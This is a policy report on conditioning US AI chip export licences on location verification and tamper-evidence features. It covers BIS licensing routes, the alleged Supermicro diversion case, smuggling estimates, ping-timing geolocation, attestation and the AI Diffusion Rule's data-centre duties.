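# Conditioning US AI chip export licences on location verification and security features

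## How does the United States control AI chip exports, and where can a condition attach?

AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models in data centres. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. Sellers need government approval to export certain chips to certain destinations, and that approval can depend on requirements called licence conditions. Since 2025, members of Congress and some researchers have pressed for a new kind of condition, which would require the chip itself to carry technology that lets someone check its location remotely or that reveals tampering.

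The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It writes the rules, issues licences and handles enforcement. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the President regulates exports mainly through Commerce, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. The Act exempts BIS from the public notice-and-comment procedure that slows most federal rulemaking, so the agency can add or drop a condition quickly. In January 2026, for example, it rewrote its policy on chips for China in a rule that took effect the day it was published.

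Every item on the control list has a classification number, and two of them matter for AI. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers circuit boards and computers, including servers, that contain them. The current structure of 3A090 comes from a rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2023). The same rule added matching entries to nine classification numbers so that a product does not escape the controls by being listed elsewhere. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

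### Three routes to approval

An exporter applies for an individual licence to ship named goods to named parties for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a quantity and a dollar value, normally for four years. Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, the licence can also carry conditions. The exporter is responsible for meeting them unless a condition is directed at another party. The exporter must also send the conditions in writing to the parties they bind, and may have to collect signed acknowledgements. BIS can revoke the licence without notice.

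Under the same regulation, a licence's conditions lapse if the goods later qualify for export without a licence or under a standing exception. A buyer who accepted regular location checks as a condition of a 2026 licence would no longer be bound by them once BIS relaxed the control on that chip. This is a realistic possibility, because AI chips go out of date fast and BIS has relaxed controls before.

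A licence exception lets a defined class of exports go ahead without an individual licence. BIS writes the conditions into the exception, and an exporter who cannot meet them has to apply for a licence. One exception for advanced chips requires the exporter to notify BIS first and, if approved, to quote an authorisation number in the shipping filing, according to the bureau's *License exceptions*. Another, for small orders, dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS disowned four months later. According to the filing notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, provided that the sale did not go through a distributor and that the buyer told BIS on reaching the limit.

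Under the validated end user route, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vets a buyer once, and exporters can then ship to it repeatedly. BIS's *Part 748* lists what the reviewing committee considers, including the buyer's compliance record, its consent to on-site reviews by US officials and its ability to guard against diversion, which is the movement of an exported chip to a country or user for which it was not approved. An approved data-centre operator may use the chips only at its own authorised sites and must send BIS an inventory twice a year. In May 2026, this text still had the form that the Diffusion Rule gave it. BIS had announced the rule's end a year earlier, but the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) reported in mid-2026 that BIS had never formally removed the rule and was instead not enforcing it.

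On all three routes, a condition can attach only to an approval. Until late 2026 BIS in practice required no licence for a server sold to an ordinary Malaysian or Singaporean company, so there was no approval to attach a condition to. That changed on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a new rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS cited the risk of diversion. The rule excludes buyers with US headquarters on the condition that the exporter reports the transaction.

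### What a condition can bind, and how hard

A condition can concern the chip, the place where it will run, or the conduct of the company that sells it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set all three kinds in its January 2026 rule on exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 (a total processing performance, or TPP, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second), if the applicant meets a list of requirements. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse to license exports of these chips.

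An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's technical specifications before export, and it may test a sample from each batch. The buyer's site must have physical security, and the buyer must screen its customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States.

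The existing condition on the chip is met before export, when a laboratory measures the speed of a sample. That test does not show where the rest of the batch will be in a year. A location check would also be a condition on the chip, but somebody would have to keep meeting it for as long as the control lasts.

The January rule is structured as a reward. An exporter who ignores the list breaks no law but still faces the old presumption of refusal. A mandate would instead bar the export of any chip without the required feature. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act as a mandate under which chips covered by 3A090 and 4A090 would need "chip security mechanisms" before export.

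The distinction between a mandate and a reward is less clear in practice than on paper. If exporters to a market would almost certainly be refused a licence without the reward, it is in effect a mandate for that market. If they can ship without a licence, the reward has no value. It works as a separate incentive only when exporters could get approval without it, but that approval would be slow, uncertain or capped.

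### Where a server goes missing

Most AI chips sold abroad are designed by a US company and made by a foreign one, and the designer often does not sell directly to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

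BIS knows much more about where chips are first exported than about where they end up. It looks for diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad. These methods have caught violators, but none of them routinely tracks a server after delivery. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Inspectors could in principle check in person, but there are few of them for the volume of goods. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) attributes much of the problem to a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this would still not close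 the gap.

The largest case so far suggests that more visits alone might not help much. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in South-East Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many were assembled in the United States and sent to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, but give no firm figure for the rest.

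The manufacturer's compliance staff grew suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases that made Company-1 seem to have room for everything it was buying. They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas.

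These are allegations, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reports that the trial has moved to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said that the company was deceived. If the account is broadly right, every check in it relied on something a determined person could copy, such as a sticker, a lease or a box. Supporters of chip security features want inspectors to rely instead on an identity built into the chip that nobody can remove. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors unsealed the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

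### How much smuggling there is

There was already evidence of AI chip diversion in 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Much more has emerged since, including a plea deal over 1,776 H100s, but the quantity diverted is still unsettled.

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is a model in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which has a median of 466,000 chips and a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Smugglers prefer newer and faster chips, so the total is larger when measured in computing power, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres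 abroad.

Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and by journalists, about 157,000 chips, then discounted the total for error and scaled it up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it estimated sales inside China, where selling these chips is not a crime, by multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each one handles. This gave a median of about 700,000.

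The first method depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 per cent and a range from 10 to 80 (a footnote gives 60, not 80), guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is reasonable when there are no data on the crime itself, but it means much of the headline figure rests on an analogy. The method also relies on a few large cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the allegations. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the number of chips the company reportedly imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites, and a chip missing from a site in Malaysia has not necessarily gone to China.

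The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Its median of about 140,000 is close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS. Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, but this one is large and is on the route one would expect from the smuggling cases.

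Smuggled chips probably number in the hundreds of thousands, and BIS has the legal power to make approval depend on a feature that would help find them, but writing a condition does not create the feature. A licence primarily binds the exporter, which may well be a server maker that cannot redesign Nvidia's chips. Only the chip's designer can build in the feature, and the condition affects the designer indirectly, through the sales it could lose or gain. Smuggling alone gives the designer little reason to act, because someone has already paid for a chip by the time it goes missing.

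## How can a chip's location be checked and tampering be shown?

Most proposals for a location condition rely on timing. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close by. Engineers call this ping-based location verification. Nvidia's recent chips already have most of what the method needs. Physical tampering is harder to show, and AI chips do not yet have most of the features needed to reveal it.

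### Timing a reply

As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the chip first opens an encrypted connection to the landmark server over the internet. The server sends a challenge, which should be a value it has never used before, and starts its clock. The chip signs the challenge with a private key unique to that chip, which the chip's owner should not be able to read. When the answer arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. The server does all the timing, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock.

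The time sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, t is the round-trip time, p is the time the chip spends processing the challenge, and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, puts v at about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time in fibre therefore adds about 100 km to the bound. Overestimating p would make the bound too tight, so a cautious operator would subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, or nothing.

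Suppose a company declares that a chip is near Singapore, and the chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. If none of that time is subtracted for processing, the chip is at most 400 km away by fibre. Sanya, on the southern coast of the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 1,980 km from Singapore. The chip cannot be on Hainan, because a signal in fibre would need almost 20 milliseconds to reach Sanya and return, even along a perfectly straight cable. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be up to 600 km away, but the round trip to Sanya would still take about 13 milliseconds.

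But the 4-millisecond reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away, so a reply from there could arrive in 3 milliseconds, and the Malaysian state of Johor is just across the strait. This matters for how BIS words a condition, because timing can support "not in China" much more easily than "at the address on the licence". For instance, a timing check would often be too coarse to confirm that a validated end user's chips are at its authorised sites.

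No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a distance bound based on that speed always holds. But IAPS tried this bound on real ping times and found that it would often fail to clear nearby chips, perhaps in more than half of cases. A bound based on the speed of light in fibre clears more of them, but it assumes that the signal travelled by fibre.

### Why one server is rarely enough

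A single server places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. Using several servers narrows the possible area to where their circles overlap. If the declared site is outside even one circle, the chip is somewhere else.

Nearly all network errors make replies slower. Congestion, detours and slow equipment add time, and nothing on an ordinary internet route makes a reply faster than the cable allows. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. A slow reply could therefore come from almost anywhere, including the place where the chip is supposed to be.

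The usual remedy is to ping the chip repeatedly and keep the fastest reply. A later technical outline with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 pings from each server. The servers, whose locations are known, also ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in each region. Each server uses these measurements to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for every delay, set so that about 95 per cent of the observations fall within it. This makes the circles smaller but gives up the physical guarantee, because the true distance was greater than the curve allowed in the remaining 5 per cent or so. A regulator might reasonably use the curve to pick out chips for a closer look and the speed-of-light bound for anything it had to defend in court.

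IAPS worked through two cases with real network data and a server in Osaka. A reply from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km from the server. This bound is loose, since Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, but it still rules out China. It does not rule out North Korea, which IAPS discounts because the country's connections are so poor. A reply from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds each way, which gives a maximum distance of 4,848 km. Much of China is within that range, so the test could not show that the chip was outside China, and an investigator would have a reason to ask about it.

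The best recent measurements on AI hardware come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented machines and timed them from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published locations. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, timings from 168 devices gave a position within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km of that device. For an older V100, where the nearest usable device was farther away, the position was within 270 km of the declared site. In another test, with only 30 distant reference points, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the measurements could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia.

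These results show that accuracy depends mainly on how close the nearest servers are. But they come from machines whose operators had no reason to mislead anyone, and the RIPE Atlas timings located the host machine on the network without requiring a signature from the chip. Alpay and Alpay also had to discard one device because its registered location was plainly wrong. In an enforcement scheme, someone would have to verify the landmark servers' locations.

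Other experiments give similar figures. The later outline cites work by Kohls and Diaz (2022) that found a median error of under 100 km in Europe using 80 servers, and comparable precision in the United States using 450. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but too large to distinguish Singapore from Johor.

Estimates of how many servers the world would need differ by about a factor of ten, mostly because they are for different goals. IAPS thinks several dozen would be enough to show that chips are not in a restricted country. North America or Western Europe would need only a few because they are so far from China, while parts of East and South-East Asia would need one for each large city. AI Frontiers estimates that good accuracy everywhere would take fewer than 500. An operator could rent most of the servers from cloud companies.

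### Proving which chip replied

A fast reply from Singapore helps verify a chip's location only if it comes from the chip named in the export records. The proof is attestation, a signed statement from the chip giving its identity and its firmware, the built-in software that runs when it starts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on the two generations that include the H100 and the B200. Nvidia fuses a key into each chip. A protected part of the chip, called the root of trust, uses the key to establish the chip's identity and also checks the firmware. The chip starts only if Nvidia has signed the firmware, and the hardware then blocks any change to it until the next restart.

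Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which companies already use to run sensitive work on rented machines. The customer wants proof that the machine is genuine before sending any data. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks attestations from the H100 and B200, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation for the newer Rubin chips. Nvidia has authenticated firmware since the V100, but the on-chip root of trust and attested start-up arrived only with the Hopper generation, so the A100, from the generation before, has neither.

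To turn attestation into a location check, the chip's designer has to add software that answers landmark servers. IAPS expects that existing Nvidia and AMD chips could do this after a firmware update. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that adding the software would not be much work for Nvidia. Avellar reports that a rough version has already run on H100s, and Nvidia has since built its own software on the same principle. An AI chip generally cannot manage the internet connection by itself, so the ordinary processor next to it has to relay messages. Under the later outline, this processor should only relay the signed reply and must never be able to produce one.

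There is less agreement about whether the current keys and firmware are secure enough. Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from other people, including whoever runs the machine. In export enforcement, the chip's owner is the one under suspicion and can keep the chip in a private building for years. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Nvidia has also not published full specifications, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how secure the system is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct its workings from scattered sources.

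A chip should also refuse to go back to older firmware, which may have flaws that the designer has since fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have this protection, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be necessary. It estimates that ping-based tracking would take two to four years, whereas Avellar lists it among the methods possible in about one year. The estimates probably differ partly because the opponents differ. A treaty between rival states has to hold against a government that is determined to cheat, while an export condition can be useful if it catches resellers and shell companies.

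Tee and Happel propose a second proof of identity that does not depend on the stored key. No two chips are exactly alike, so a program that makes parts of a chip race one another produces a pattern unique to that chip. The designer would record patterns for each chip before sale, and a server would later request one of them. In a test of 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it every time.

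This is promising but far from ready. Nobody has yet shown that the patterns survive shipping, ageing and temperature changes, or that they stay distinct across hundreds of thousands of chips. Runs are also slow, at about 2.9 seconds each, and by the formula above a 1 per cent uncertainty in that time (29 milliseconds) would add 2,900 km to the bound. For now, the fingerprint could confirm which chip is answering, but a separate, faster exchange would be needed to locate it.

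### When a chip does not answer

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar notes that the method therefore cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Chips on the route alleged in the Supermicro case might never have replied from the declared site, and their silence would have been the only sign of diversion. That silence would be useful only if a licence condition set a deadline for each chip's first reply.

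A chip's failure to respond proves nothing by itself. The chip may be in storage or behind a firewall that hasn't been configured to let the messages through, and some operators keep their machines off the internet for security. The chip may also have broken. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would lose around 450 a year to ordinary failures. A regulator could tell these from missing chips only if owners had to report failures, sales and retirements, and somebody kept a register.

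If a reply takes too long to rule out a restricted country, IAPS would similarly have the regulator treat the chip's location as unproven, whatever the reason for the delay. The later outline proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the delays persist. Both approaches are sensible, but owners with poor connections would have to show in some other way that their chips had not moved.

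A chip can keep working normally after failing a location check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* distinguishes verification, which only establishes roughly where a chip is, from geofencing, which restricts or disables a chip outside an approved area. Geofencing may require the chip to determine its own location reliably. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus described a design in which the chip measures its distance from trusted servers during startup. Geofencing is more demanding than verification because a mistake would stop a paying customer's machine.

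### How timing compares with other checks

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of check: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory management tools and geolocation. They divided geolocation into satellite positioning (GPS), methods that infer a location from the networks a chip connects to, and ping timing. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

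The most precise methods failed. IAPS puts the error at 3 to 100 metres for GPS in most cases, 50 to 500 metres for network-based methods in most cities, and 10 to 1,000 km for timing. But ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, easy to imitate, and often do not reach the inside of a data centre. Network-based methods depend on public systems that were not designed to resist deception. For an export condition, knowing for certain that a chip is within 400 km of Singapore is more useful than having a street address that its owner could have made up.

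Satellites may still help near borders, where timing is too coarse. O'Gara and colleagues mention newer services that are harder to imitate, such as the authenticated signal of Europe's Galileo system. The owner would have to install an antenna, and some designs would also need a secure clock near the chip.

Avellar agrees with CSET that physical inspection and timing are highly effective, but rates video only medium because a company could stage the scene or generate it with AI. An auditor can make faking harder by directing the camera live and asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

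Avellar and CSET disagree about mail-in inspection. In Avellar's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it likely that the chips were already in the country. Avellar rates this as highly effective, but CSET considers mail-in inspection not secure enough. Its security probably depends largely on what the embassy staff do with the chip. If they only read the serial number on the label, the check has the weakness that the Supermicro defendants allegedly exploited with a hair dryer. If they power up the chip and request an attestation, the check is much stronger.

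The same is true of a visit to a data centre. Avellar recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels. Attestation from a running chip could also confirm the serial number, Avellar adds, though it takes more time. Feldgoise sees physical inspection as a supplement to timing, most useful for following up a suspicious result. CSET would still let companies start with any method that meets the four criteria. That seems right for a licence condition, since a buyer with an isolated network could choose inspections and everyone else could use the method that CSET found cheaper for each diverted chip it detects.

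### Showing that someone has interfered with a chip

Every remote check relies on the chip being unaltered. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection against tampering. A tamper-evident feature lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not stop it. A tamper-resistant feature makes an attack too expensive for some but not all attackers. A tamper-respondent feature reacts when it detects an attack, for example by erasing the chip's keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for a protection that no relevant attacker could defeat, and no feature on a current AI chip meets that standard.

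Attestation already provides a kind of tamper evidence for software. If someone alters the firmware, the chip should either fail to start with it or produce a report that does not match the expected one, and a remote server can detect this. No equivalent for physical tampering is in general use on AI chips. A seal or special mounting can show that somebody has opened a server or removed a chip, but an inspector has to go and look at it. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its surveillance cameras in containers that show whether anyone has opened them.

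An enclosure with sensors could detect an intrusion and respond to it. It might contain a fine electrical mesh that registers any break, or fill the space inside with radio waves and measure changes in how they reflect. If it detected an intrusion, it could erase the key that the chip uses to identify itself, so the chip could never again pass a location check. Some commercial security modules, the small computers that banks and others use to guard keys, already erase their keys this way.

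O'Gara and colleagues explain why engineers cannot just put the same protective enclosure around an AI chip. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape without leaving a gap in the protection. Technicians also need to reach the hardware to repair it. False alarms that would be tolerable on one device become a serious nuisance in a cluster of thousands, where each one might interrupt weeks of work.

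| Feature | What it adds | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Key in hardware, signed firmware, attestation | Proof of identity and of unaltered firmware | On Nvidia chips since the Hopper generation |
| Signed replies to landmark servers | A maximum distance from a known place | Needs a firmware and software update, plus the servers |
| Hardware fingerprint | Identification without the stored key | Needs only software; small-scale tests |
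| Stronger protection against old firmware | More trust in the chip's replies | May need a new chip |
| Seals and tamper-evident mountings | Visible signs of opening or removal | Known techniques, little tested on AI hardware |
| Sensing enclosure that erases keys | Automatic response to physical interference | In use on other devices; needs redesign for AI chips |

The measures in the first two rows are enough for a basic location condition, and BIS could ask for them without waiting for a new generation of chips. A condition that required strong protection against physical tampering would have to wait for new chip designs. O'Gara and colleagues warn that significant design changes could take several years to reach production, and chipmakers are meanwhile selling more and more chips without them.

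## How did the AI Diffusion Rule tie approval to verification, and what replaced it?

BIS has written location verification into its regulations once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required some data-centre companies that wanted large numbers of chips to explain how they could show that the chips had stayed in the approved country, and BIS offered signal timing as an example. BIS never enforced the rule. It abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying, and removed most of its text from the regulations in November 2026. The approvals and rules that followed rely mainly on paperwork, customer screening and site security.

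### The data-centre programme of 2024

The passage on signal timing grew out of the validated end user (VEU) programme, which originally covered companies in China and India. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. Operators could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a licence, including the Gulf states, Vietnam and parts of Central Asia, but not from countries under a US arms embargo. According to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024), the aim was to make shipments easier for operators that had passed a thorough review of their physical security and cybersecurity.

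Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce must vote unanimously to admit a company to the Validated End-User programme, but can remove one by majority vote. According to BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the committee considered the applicant's record, ability to prevent diversion, technology plans, and relationships with US and foreign companies under the 2024 rules, as well as the export controls of the country where it operated.

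An approved operator's twice-yearly inventory had to show when each chip had arrived and who had received it. The operator also had to describe how it was using its computing power, list its customers and explain what each was doing. BIS treated the information in an application as a continuing representation, so an operator had to report any material change promptly.

This would have given BIS far more information than it usually has about a chip after delivery. But the operator would have supplied nearly all of it, and the only independent check would have been a visit by US officials. The 2024 regulation did not provide for checking the chips' location remotely.

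### Three groups of countries and four ceilings

Three months later BIS extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that the main danger outside China was large clusters of chips, because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips working together. It therefore tried to control how much computing power could build up in each place. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the most advanced models.

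The rule put countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those countries could generally buy chips there without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on to companies from outside the group. The second was China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed destinations, where BIS still presumed it would refuse a licence. The third was all other countries, including India, Brazil, Singapore and the Gulf states.

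Buyers in the third group faced limits measured in total processing performance (TPP). The approximate chip numbers below are based on about 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Route | Ceiling | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Individual licences | 790 million TPP per country, in total for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National VEU | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
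| Universal VEU | 25 per cent of the company's computing power outside the partner countries, and 7 per cent in any one country there | Depends on the company's size |

The small-order exception required paperwork but no security measures. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the annual limit, and the exporter had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Nobody had to check afterwards that the buyer still had the chips. Researchers later proposed reserving an exception of this kind for chips with security features.

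A company without validated status needed an individual licence for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until the country's allocation ran out and then refuse. BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Licences would normally last one year, and applicants had to attach a purchase order for the quantity requested.

The validated routes allowed far more chips. A company with National VEU status could have held about 120,000 H100s in one country by early 2026, more than twice what all of that country's unvalidated buyers could import under licences over three years. BIS set the National ceilings about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Universal VEU status let companies based in the partner countries, such as the large US cloud providers, build in most of the world under one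 authorisation. American companies with this status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Chips sent to validated companies did not count towards a country's cap.

BIS intended the gap between the ceilings as an incentive, and wrote in the preamble that the country allocations would encourage companies to qualify for validated status. An operator that wanted to expand a data centre past a certain size would have to accept security duties, and could keep expanding only while it met them. This was in effect a conditional control, but BIS attached the conditions to the buyer instead of the chip.

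Companies could have evaded the ceilings in two obvious ways. First, the small-order limit applied to each buyer, so ten seemingly unrelated shell companies could together have bought about 17,000 H100s a year. The small-order exception excluded distributors, but many smuggling cases start with a company that claims to be the final user. Second, chips that a company lost, scrapped or resold no longer counted towards its ceiling, so it could have hidden a diverted chip by reporting it as broken, which would also have made room for a replacement.

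### What a validated data centre had to do

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out the duties for both kinds of validated company. Although BIS called them guidelines, most are firm requirements, and a company that failed to meet them could lose its status everywhere.

The physical security requirements barred windows in areas that held servers. The operator needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

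The cybersecurity duties were heavier. Data centres had to meet controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Operators had to log how people used their systems. Those holding the most advanced model weights had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave. Much of this would have done more to prevent the theft of models than the theft of servers.

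The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access. It had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one of those countries. It also needed a programme for detecting insider threats.

The supply-chain duties addressed diversion more directly. The operator had to agree a shipment security plan with the chip provider, keep a chain of custody, guard against theft and tampering, and count the chips on arrival. It had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS. These duties would have covered chips in transit, which timing-based checks cannot locate. The operator also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and to dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.

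Every February and August, each validated company had to give BIS a full account of its chips, facility by facility, including those it had bought but not yet installed. The account had to cover losses, failures and resales. A company with Universal status had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under that authorisation. BIS could audit records and sites. A company could get National status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States.

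One duty required operators to put in place "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". BIS did not say what these should be, and no AI chip on sale had strong protection against physical tampering. An operator could probably have met the duty with signed firmware, attestation and seals on its servers. The clause was so general that it seems unlikely to have led a chipmaker to change a design.

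### How a company could show that chips had not moved

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what applicants had to submit, required only applicants for National VEU status to outline their ability to verify that controlled chips had not left the country BIS had approved, for example "from the ping times to nearby secure servers". The guidelines do not mention checking location by timing.

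This is the landmark-server method, and BIS sensibly asked about the country rather than the address. But timing alone could not have distinguished Singapore from Johor, so a Singaporean operator would have needed other evidence that its chips had not crossed the border.

The clause was a weak legal duty, though, because it only required an applicant to describe its ability to verify location. BIS set no accuracy standard, no schedule of checks and no penalty for a chip that failed to respond, and the words "for example" let the applicant propose inspections or an inventory system instead. The committee could have rejected a company for a poor answer or asked for more information. If BIS applied the principle of continuing representations from the 2024 programme, a company that promised regular timing checks and then dropped them would also have had to report the change. The approval process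 might therefore have made the clause binding, but BIS never tested this.

Omitting Universal VEU applicants makes sense, because they had permission to build in many countries and BIS regarded their home governments as reliable. It also means the largest cloud companies, which would have had the most chips abroad, did not have to answer the question.

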